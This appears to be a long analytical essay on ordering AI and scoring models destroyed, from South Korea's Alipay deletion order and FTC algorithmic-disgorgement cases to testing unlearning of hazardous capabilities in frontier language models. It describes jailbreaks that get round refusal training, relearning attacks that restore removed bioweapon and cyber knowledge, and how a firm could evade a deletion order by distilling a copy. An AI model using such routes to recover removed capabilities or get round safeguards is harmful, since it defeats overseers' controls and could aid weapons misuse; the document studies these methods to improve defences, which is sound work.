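An auditor looking for intent needs mostly process evidence, such as emails, earlier versions of the model and notes on why developers added an input. Statistics can support this evidence. If a flag predicts nothing except a borrower's group, and a developer added it by hand soon after the lender deleted race, the lender will struggle to explain why. The lender has an innocent explanation if software picked the flag from hundreds of candidates. Commenters asked the Bureau to state that statistical imbalances alone can't prove intentional discrimination, but the Bureau left that question to the courts.

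A lender might also learn from an audit that an input is a proxy and decide to keep it. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has required proof that officials adopted a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely that they knew about the effect. If courts apply the same standard to lenders, a lender that keeps a proxy because it improves predictions would probably not be liable.

Fixing the problem can also be risky, since a lender that switches models to approve more Black applicants might face a claim of intentional discrimination against others. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, comments from industry groups suggested that lenders might therefore stop looking for unequal effects. Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, but it declined to add that to the rule.

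The audit can become evidence against the lender. Regulation B protects the results of some self-tests, such as sending in test applicants, but not statistical analysis of a lender's existing loan files, which is how an auditor normally looks for a proxy.

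## What happens when a regulator orders a whole model destroyed?

A regulator can order a company to delete a whole model, rather than just a record or a feature. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to delete a scoring model it had built on data that people never agreed to share with it. *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case* (Lee and Swift, 2025) called this a rare cross-border enforcement move.

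### The Alipay order

Apple can bill a customer for several small purchases at once, but it then risks the customer being unable to pay. To judge that risk, Apple used a non-sufficient funds (NSF) score, which rated customers from 0 to 100 (Yun, 2025, *Kakao Pay and Apple fined 8.3 billion won for sharing user data*). Apple hired Alipay to calculate the score, and Alipay got the data from Kakao Pay, a South Korean payment app.

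The country's Personal Information Protection Commission, PIPC (2025), found that Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on 16 million users in three batches in 2018 so that Alipay could build the model. The data covered 24 items, including phone numbers and email addresses scrambled into codes, account balances, and the number of top-ups and payments in the past seven days. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, on about 40 million people in total. Alipay used this data to calculate their scores and update the model.

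South Korea's financial supervisor found the transfers when it inspected Kakao Pay's overseas payments business between May and July 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Pay Transferred Customer Information of Over 40 Million to China's Alibaba*. The privacy regulator later fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million), or about 10 cents per user, and fined Apple 2.4 billion won. It ordered Alipay to destroy the model but did not fine the company.

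Destruction suited this case better than it would suit an ordinary erasure request. The PIPC's account mentions no training data apart from the unlawful data. If there was no other data, Alipay would have had nothing left to train a reference model on.

### Kakao Pay's defence

Kakao Pay argued that it had only helped Apple prevent fraudulent payments, and that Alipay was Kakao Pay's contractor. Outsourcing the work would not have required the same consent as giving data to a third party. The Seoul Administrative Court rejected Kakao Pay's argument on 11 June 2026. It found that Alipay worked for Apple, which used the score to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases separately or together (Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*).

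Users had agreed to let Kakao Pay use their data to identify them and settle their bills. The court ruled that this consent did not cover the score, according to Sung's *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (2026). It also noted that Kakao Pay had sent data on people who didn't use Apple's services. Fewer than 20% of Kakao Pay's users had registered it with Apple. The fraud defence is weakest for the people who didn't use Apple's services, because scoring someone who never buys anything from Apple can't protect Apple from fraud. Their records may have improved the model, but they hadn't agreed to that either.

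Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June, saying it wanted a clearer legal line between outsourcing and sharing data (손, 2026, *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소*). Two weeks later, *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized… Fintech Industry on Edge* (Kang, 2026) reported that financial regulators had notified the company of a separate fine of about 13 billion won and that police were investigating. Fintech companies worry that, under the ruling, their ordinary arrangements with outside fraud-detection and credit-scoring firms could also count as data sharing that needs consent.

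The lawsuit concerns Kakao Pay's own penalties, so winning the appeal wouldn't directly cancel the order against Alipay. But it would weaken the reason for that order, because the PIPC told Alipay to destroy the model on the ground that the transfers were unlawful.

### Did Alipay destroy the model?

Neither the PIPC nor Alipay appears to have said publicly that the model has been destroyed. The PIPC announced the order without giving a deadline or explaining how anyone would check.

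The regulator does follow up its orders. In December 2025 it reported on 108 orders and recommendations with deadlines between October 2024 and June 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea flags 95% follow-through on privacy corrective orders* (2025). Alipay's order could have been among them, but the published summaries don't name it. Even if it was, the 95% figure wouldn't show that Alipay had complied, because the 103 successful cases include companies that had only submitted a plan (Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements*, 2025). The next check, in May 2026, covered orders from the second half of 2025, which leaves out Alipay's (Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission announced Worldcoin's implementation of corrective orders*).

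The PIPC was more explicit with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In April 2025 it ordered the company to delete data it had exported and to undergo follow-up compliance audits, according to a commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Kakao Pay's daily transfers had stopped eight months before the order against Alipay. The model's inputs included a user's activity over the past seven days, so it could no longer produce up-to-date scores for Kakao Pay's users. Destroying the model would mainly stop Alipay from putting what it had learned to other uses, such as scoring the users of another payment app. Such reuse would be hard to detect from South Korea.

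### Model deletion in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to delete models, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. None of the cases below involves finance, but the orders are more detailed than the public account of Alipay's order.

The FTC told the political data firm Cambridge Analytica in 2019 to delete algorithms that came from Facebook users' data, but the law firm Skadden (2021) described the later order against Everalbum as the first of its kind. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. It used customers' photos to develop facial recognition, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

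The FTC made the order final in May 2021. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its "Affected Work Product", the order's term for any models or algorithms the company had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from its users. It also had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and data from users who did not give express consent within 90 days.

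In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, sent the FTC a report confirming that it had deleted the models. The report is only the company's own statement, though Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law firm's review, takes it as showing that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. FTC orders usually require a company to swear to such reports under penalty of perjury, and the FTC can ask for more records. An executive who signs a false report therefore takes a serious personal risk, which is a good reason to believe a report about a model that everyone at the company knows of. It is a weaker reason to believe that no unknown copies remain, because an executive can honestly swear that the company deleted everything it found.

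Later orders covered WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The December 2023 Rite Aid case was partly about what the model did. The FTC alleged that the chain's facial recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, so deleting the system also removed the cause of the harm.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

The FTC may be moving away from this remedy. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. According to the FTC, OkCupid had given an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location data, against its own privacy policy. The settlement permanently bans both companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It doesn't require anyone to delete anything, and Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes it also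 lacks the continuing compliance duties found in many earlier orders.

At a conference that day, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He said all options remain open, but a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) add that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require deletion either.

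The photos went to Clarifai, which makes facial-recognition software. The FTC did not name Clarifai in its announcement or accuse it of wrongdoing. Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified this to the FTC on 7 April, according to a document that Reuters saw. On 16 April, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos (PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026)).

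The public evidence that the models are gone is therefore Clarifai's statement to a politician, and no order required the company to delete them. Clarifai received the photos in 2014, so it had almost 12 years to build on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive through licences to other companies or in derived models.

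### What an order can miss

The most obvious gap in a destruction order is that copies of the model may survive, because developers leave model files in back-ups, on test systems and on customers' servers. An auditor can compute a digital fingerprint of the model file and search the company's systems for matches. This search finds only exact copies, because changing one weight even slightly produces a completely different fingerprint. An order against the developer also may not bind a customer who already has the model.

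Successor models are harder to define. Alipay kept updating its model with new data, so by 2024 it had probably produced many versions, and an order to destroy "the model" should explicitly cover all of them. Alipay had also learned which inputs were useful, and a deletion order would not erase its developers' knowledge. If they had found that a low balance and few recent top-ups predict failed payments, they could use that to build a similar model from lawful data.

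A company could delete a model but keep a table of the latest score it gave each person and go on making decisions with it. NSF scores would go out of date quickly, but a score for long-term credit risk could remain useful for a year or more. 박 (2026) reported in *카카오페이 판결 후폭풍* that the court in the Kakao Pay case treated the 24 items and the score as in substance the same information. The court was deciding whether Kakao Pay had shared data with Apple, but the same reasoning would support deleting the scores too.

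A company can also train a new model on the old one's outputs. Suppose the lender unlawfully obtained the records of all 50 borrowers in the leaf that predicts a 10% chance of default. It runs 50,000 applicants whose data it holds lawfully through the old model, trains a new tree to reproduce the scores, and deletes the old tree and the 50 records. The new tree still predicts 10% for similar applicants, although its training file contains none of those 50 borrowers.

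This would defeat one of the better tests for record erasure. An auditor who reran the training on that file would get exactly the model in use and might conclude that it was clean. To find the problem, the auditor would have to ask where the outcome column came from. The auditor should be suspicious if the file already has outcomes for all of last week's applicants.

An order's wording determines how much of this it covers. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* quotes the Cambridge Analytica order, which was broader than the one against Everalbum. The table applies each order's wording to a credit model.

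| Order | What the company had to delete, besides the original data | Stored scores? | A model trained on the old model's outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | "any information or work product" that originated, even partly, from the data | Yes | Probably |
| Everalbum, 2021 | models or algorithms developed, even partly, with the data | Probably not | Unclear |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from the images | Yes | Probably |
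| Alipay, 2025 | the model that calculates NSF scores | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Everalbum wording does not make clear whether the order covers a new model developed using the old one, because the new model's developer would not have used the biometric information itself. Soon after the settlement, the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked how far the duty extends to derived models, and whether the order destroys a company's intellectual property rights or only stops the company from using them.

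Broad wording creates the opposite problem of covering too much. Suppose a lender used an unlawful model to decide whom to approve, and later trained a lawful-looking model on how those borrowers repaid. The repayments are real, but the lender has them only for borrowers it approved using the old model. Read literally, "in part" could cover the new model and every model after it, long after the unlawful data had stopped making a noticeable difference.

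Destroying a model can also remove the evidence needed to enforce the order. An auditor might recognise a derived model by the old model's unusual mistakes, but only with a record of them. A regulator could therefore have the old model score a set of invented applicants before the company deletes it. Suppose the old model makes unusual mistakes on 20 of them, and a model built separately would have a 10% chance of repeating each one. If those chances are independent, the separate model would repeat eight or more of the mistakes only about once in 2,400 cases. Models trained on similar data often share mistakes, so this much overlap would justify demanding the training records but would not prove a breach.

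### Is destruction a good remedy?

The main argument for ordering a model destroyed is that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it, as Rebecca Kelly Slaughter wrote when she was an FTC commissioner. Another commissioner at the time, Rohit Chopra, called the Everalbum requirement an "important course correction", according to the JOLT Digest. A company that only has to delete the data can keep the product, and a fine of 10 cents per user may be cheaper than obtaining the data lawfully.

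Destroying the whole model also spares the regulator a technical dispute. When unlawful data are mixed with lawful data, a company could argue for years about how much the unlawful data influenced the model, or offer an unlearning method that the regulator can't check.

But the size of the penalty depends more on how easily the company can rebuild than on how badly it behaved. A lender with plenty of lawful data could delete a scorecard and replace it the same day. A company that spent months training a large fraud model could lose most of its value, even if only a few of the training records were unlawful.

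When a model was trained on both lawful and unlawful records, the regulator would do better to order the company to retrain it from scratch without the unlawful ones and let an outsider rerun the training. The company would then lose what those records contributed, and the regulator could punish the misconduct with a fine. This works only if the regulator can impose fines. The FTC couldn't fine OkCupid for a first violation of this kind, which makes deletion more important in such cases.

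Even complete destruction doesn't take back the money or customers a company gained while using the model. Everalbum closed the Ever app in August 2020, before the settlement, but Paravision was still in business after the order, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021).

Other people may also depend on the model. If a payment firm has to switch off its fraud model overnight, its customers could lose money before the firm has a replacement. A deadline like Everalbum's 90 days avoids that, but it also gives a dishonest company time to train a replacement on the old model's outputs. The regulator could reduce that risk by recording the old model's answers on the first day and requiring the company to log every use of it until the deadline.

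## How is the removal of capabilities from frontier AI tested?

South Korea's regulator could order Alipay to destroy its scoring model because the model did only one task. A frontier model does thousands, so its developer would rather remove one dangerous capability and keep the rest. Researchers test the removal mainly by trying to restore the capability, and they usually succeed if the developer removed it after training.

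### Refusing a task and being unable to do it

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have the explanation stored in its weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Users can often get around this training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer anyway, but a jailbreak can't extract information that the weights don't contain.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly for a single fact. Governments founded the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose they had done so in 1949, and a developer had trained a model on the facts of that world and then applied the same unlearning method. If the method really removes the date, the finished weights should follow the same probability distribution in both worlds. In symbols,

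$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0,$$

where $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ is the weights after training, $U$ is the unlearning method, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Certified removal makes a similar comparison between models trained with and without a record. For a large model, nobody can afford to train many copies in both worlds, so testers look for signs that the information is still there.

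Developers can remove a capability in three main ways: keeping dangerous material out of the training data, applying an unlearning method to the finished model, or training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. They can also put filters around a model to block certain questions and answers, but this leaves the capability in place.

### The WMDP benchmark and the RMU method

Much of the research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The first release had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The current version has about 3,670, including 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

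The benchmark's expert-written questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or lies close to it, because publishing dangerous questions would help attackers. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because it may recall the facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, first called CUT and later, in a revised form, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It works on the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a text. The method adjusts the weights to minimise

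$$\big\|M'(x_f)-\big(M(x_f)+c\,h\big)\big\|^2+\alpha\,\big\|M'(x_r)-M(x_r)\big\|^2.$$

$M$ and $M'$ give the activations of the original and changed models. The first term pushes the activations for a hazardous text $x_f$ in a direction $h$, by a distance set by $c$. The second term keeps the activations for a harmless text $x_r$ where they were, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In CUT, $h$ pointed from the activations for a prompt like "You are an expert at bioterrorism" towards those for the same prompt with "novice" in place of "expert". RMU uses a random direction for $h$.

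The table shows the scores Li and colleagues reported for CUT on two open models. A model that guessed would score 25%. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

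The small drop in general knowledge hid a large one in the subjects closest to the target, introductory virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge hidden in the unlearned models. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the models' activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreaks quickly succeeded on the original Yi-34B but got only gibberish from the unlearned version, though they tried just one prompt in biology and one in cybersecurity. They concluded that the method did more than superficially hide the information.

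Later tests contradicted this. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the most comprehensive of them, in which Łucki and colleagues (2024) concluded that unlearning methods mainly obscure knowledge, as refusal training does. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that much of the effect of methods like RMU comes from noise the model adds to its own processing when it detects a hazardous subject.

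*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Someone who knew no biology but was good at multiple-choice tests could therefore do much better than 29%. An unlearned model that scores close to 25% has probably lost some of its ability to process the questions, which is different from not knowing the answers.

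### Relearning tests

A relearning test measures how quickly a removed capability returns when someone trains the model further. The result is hard to interpret. If a model can answer virology questions again after a tester trains it on virology, the tester may simply have taught it the subject.

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by training on some facts and testing on others. They divided each set of questions into five parts of 157 and applied the unlearning method to all five. Then they trained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of separate historical events, so if training on four parts brings back the fifth, the model must still have stored those facts after unlearning.

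Researchers tested RMU and two other unlearning methods, mostly on Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (weights). They gave the original and unlearned models the same extra training. On facts learned in the original training, the unlearned model's accuracy then recovered to at least 88% of the original model's.

That percentage slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model gets 60% of four-choice questions right. An 88% recovery rate means the unlearned model gets about 53%. Random guessing would get 25%, which already counts as a 42% recovery rate. The unlearned model has regained 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or about 80%, which is still far too much for a developer to call the information removed.

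Deeb and Roger also used invented people with random birthdays to check that the test itself teaches a model very little about the answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the fifth part after training on the other four.

When the researchers taught the model these birthdays and then made it unlearn them, recovery rates were much lower for two of the three methods, at below 35%. Information added in a short extra round of training seems to be easier to remove than information from the original training. Researchers who test an unlearning method on invented facts they taught the model may therefore overestimate how well the method works.

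A good result on this test doesn't prove that a method removed the facts. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on four-fifths of the facts might not uncover the rest. The test also works only for separate facts. Nobody can divide programming skill into five parts that don't help with one another, so a developer who wanted to remove a model's ability to write malware couldn't use the test.

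Research in 2026 has produced unlearning methods that better resist relearning, but it has not solved the problem. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, and none prevented relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents an addition to existing methods that lowers the score on Deeb and Roger's test, even when the models being compared start from the same accuracy.

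In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 26% after a standard unlearning method was applied, but relearning raised it to 63%, roughly the original model's level. With a hardened version of the method, accuracy after the same relearning was 36%. Reporting only the 26% figure would be very misleading. *PrivUn* (2026) criticises WMDP and similar benchmarks for this reason, since they measure only what someone can see in the model's outputs and leave out attackers who change the model.

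### Leaving the material out of training

A model trained without the dangerous material should contain no hidden knowledge of it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list compiled from biology papers. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, which were 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to review some of them and restored those it classified as harmless. This review added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

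The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. For the biology tests, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every WMDP question that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model judges each answer separately, so it can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models scored near chance.

The filtered models also resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards applied after training could withstand. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly broke those safeguards, but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

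O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't very much. Those steps use less than a thousandth as much text as the models' original training, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could easily run more. The researchers think an attacker would find it harder to get good data, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. They also say that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attacker could recover. The models are small and weak by current standards, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

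Filtering clearly failed when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, because the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried. This failure of filtering may matter less than it seems, because a user who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, although a stronger model might explain a passage that the user couldn't follow.

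Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because the precise facts a model needs to help with a pathogen come from a small share of documents, while it can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

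Several newer methods try to make filtering more precise or more durable:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful texts.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model against medical knowledge at intervals during its original training. For a model with 1 billion parameters, regaining the knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.
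- *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) confines each sensitive subject to its own module, which the developer can later take out. One training run can then produce several versions of a model, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. The resulting models perform much like filtered ones.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs

The erasure of a single record was tested by comparing the model with a reference model trained without that record. But Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a language model can match a reference model's outputs almost perfectly and still keep an ability the reference model never had.

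Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only model, on texts in both languages, until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the English-only one. The earlier training had changed its outputs but left most of what it needed for Korean in its weights.

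Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, a process called distillation. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, which suggested a way to make unlearning last. A developer first applies unlearning to a model, then distils that model into a fresh one. The fresh model learns only from the old model's outputs, so it doesn't inherit abilities that remain in the old model's weights but don't show in those outputs. The copied credit model in the previous section kept the unlawful influence because that influence still affected every score the old model produced.

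Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher $\alpha$ makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required the developer to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, while filtering requires checking all of it.

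These results come from small models and from subjects that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English, or multiplication and addition. On WMDP, with a model of 2 billion parameters, the method still slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think this is because they distilled too briefly, on only 0.015% as much data as the original training. A large developer could test that explanation, but until one does, the method is unproven for the capabilities that matter most.

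### Can a model work out what it never learned?

Even perfectly removing the training data might not remove the capability. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that generative models are useful because they generalize beyond their training data. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

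Bogen and colleagues note that someone can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry. Removing only the formulas therefore leaves a model with the means to derive them, but removing high-school chemistry as well would ruin the model for students. Barez and colleagues add that a model could rebuild a software exploit from basic programming concepts. In their view, a fact is fairly localised, while a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, so there may be no particular piece to remove.

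They also argue that removal can weaken defences, because a model with no knowledge of security flaws can't warn a programmer who is about to create one. Bogen and colleagues go further and say that safety isn't a property of the model alone, because a harmless answer may give a skilled user the one piece of information they still needed to cause harm. They tell policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

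O'Brien and colleagues' results are some evidence against the concern that a model could work out removed knowledge from what it still knows. Their filtered models had plenty of general science to reason from but still scored at chance on the harder version of the biology test. Many of the removed facts come from experiments, and a model can't deduce an experimental result as it might a formula. But these were weak models answering short questions. A frontier model that can prove new theorems may be able to work out far more of what was removed, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

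The objection is stronger in cybersecurity. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that any cyber skill in its Sonnet 5 model "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". If so, a filter would have to remove much of what makes the model a good programmer.

A more practical answer to the problem of shared knowledge, proposed by Li and colleagues, is to give the public an unlearned model and approved researchers the full one, so that virologists and security staff keep the knowledge they need. Removable modules would make it cheaper to offer both versions. A filtered model could also look up sensitive facts in a database that the developer opens only to trusted users. Its ability to use supplied passages would then be an advantage.

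Both groups of critics see some use for unlearning. Barez and colleagues consider it most promising for erasing personal data. Bogen and colleagues say that regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, rather than expect perfect results. That standard is sensible for copyright or privacy, where a small failure does limited harm, but it is less reassuring for knowledge about pathogens, where one failure could be very serious.

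### What the leading laboratories do now

Anthropic and OpenAI mainly describe safeguards on how people use their models. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic says the two models have the same underlying weights, and that Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published on 1 September, describes the same arrangement. The public model therefore contains whatever dangerous abilities the restricted one has.

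Some of these safeguards switch to a less capable model, as happens when a user asks Fable 5 certain questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly to help people with ordinary health and study questions. The figure shows that the safeguard interferes less with harmless use, but it doesn't measure what the model's weights contain.

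OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Its safety overview gives evidence about behaviour, reporting that Astra responds more safely to difficult requests than an earlier model did and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its tests of whether the model behaves as intended doesn't establish reliability. The same caution applies to tests of refusal.

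Both companies also filter their training data, but they describe the filtering in general terms. Anthropic mentions "deduplication and classification", and OpenAI says that Astra's text was "curated and filtered for quality and safety". An outsider can't tell from this whether either company left out advanced virology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most frontier laboratories use basic filtering for safety. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

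Safeguards on use make more sense for these companies than for a developer that publishes its weights. Anthropic can monitor how people use Fable, block accounts, and sell the full abilities to partners it trusts. Relearning is also less of a threat while outsiders can't freely retrain the model, though that would change if someone stole the weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without the filters, so removal matters much more.

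The most specific public claims of filtering come from developers of biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. No one had tested how well this filtering holds up under further training. The study was designed to test this by training protein models of several sizes on differently filtered data and measuring how much computation it takes to recover what the filter removed.

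## Which lessons from finance carry over to frontier AI?

Work on financial models suggests five lessons for checking whether a laboratory has removed a dangerous capability from an AI model. Two of them, the warnings about leftover information and surviving copies, apply to AI at least as strongly as to finance. The other three, about reference models, training records and independent reviewers, need more adjustment, mostly because a capability differs in kind from a borrower's record.

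### Comparing with a reference model

A lender can check whether it has erased a borrower's record by comparing its model with one trained without that record. An AI laboratory would benefit from a similar standard. If an unlearned model regains some knowledge of virology after 1,000 steps of further training, a tester needs to know how much a model that had never learned virology would learn in the same 1,000 steps.

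A company the size of Anthropic could afford to train at least one full-size reference model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company would be much less willing to train a new reference model for every capability and release, since each run would tie up chips it wants for its next model.

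Small reference models are cheap to train. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 4,400 times fewer than $10^{26}$, and would cost about $32,000 on the same assumptions. A laboratory could train pairs of models at several sizes, one with the dangerous material and one without, and see whether the difference within each pair shrinks as model size increases.

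It would still have to guess what happens beyond the largest pair. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories can use pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss is an average over many kinds of text and doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes next, so it could stay on trend while a model gained one dangerous skill.

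Deciding what to leave out of the training data is a harder problem than cost. A lender removes one row, but an AI laboratory has to guess which documents teach the capability. If its filter misses some, the reference model will have the capability. An unlearned model could then match the reference model perfectly and still be dangerous. A reference model is still useful for AI, but the laboratory has to test it for the capability before treating it as the standard.

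### What the remaining knowledge reveals

After a lender deletes the data recording which of two groups each applicant belongs to, postcodes can still preserve part of the difference between the groups. Similarly, an AI model might use ordinary chemistry to reconstruct knowledge of a nerve agent that had been removed.

The postcode reveals a fixed amount of information once the lender has trained its model, but an AI model rebuilds a removed skill by reasoning, so better models can recover more of the skill. Suppose a removed procedure has ten steps and a model has to work out each one independently. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it gets the whole procedure right about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter shown to work on one model will work on the next.

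Better reasoning is less helpful for recovering removed knowledge when that knowledge comes from experiments. Removal should therefore work better for some areas of biology than for cybersecurity, where a model can run code and see whether an attack succeeds.

To measure how much information about applicants' sex survives in a lending model after that data is removed, someone has to keep a record of it. Similarly, an AI tester needs dangerous questions with known answers, and preferably an unfiltered model for comparison, so a trusted group would have to hold both securely.

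The warning about leftover information carries over well to frontier AI, but the formula for how much of a deleted feature survives doesn't, because it applies to a fixed set of inputs and a model that does no reasoning of its own.

### What training records can prove

To verify that a capability has been removed from an AI model, auditors have to test the model first, including by trying to bring the capability back. In finance, an auditor can establish whether a borrower's record is gone by rerunning the lender's training, while tests of the finished model will usually miss such a small effect. Rerunning the training works there because whether a record influenced a model depends on how the firm made it. An auditor checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen needs to know what the model can do now. An accurate log of a filtered training run isn't enough to establish that,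 because the model could have learned the subject from documents that the filter missed.

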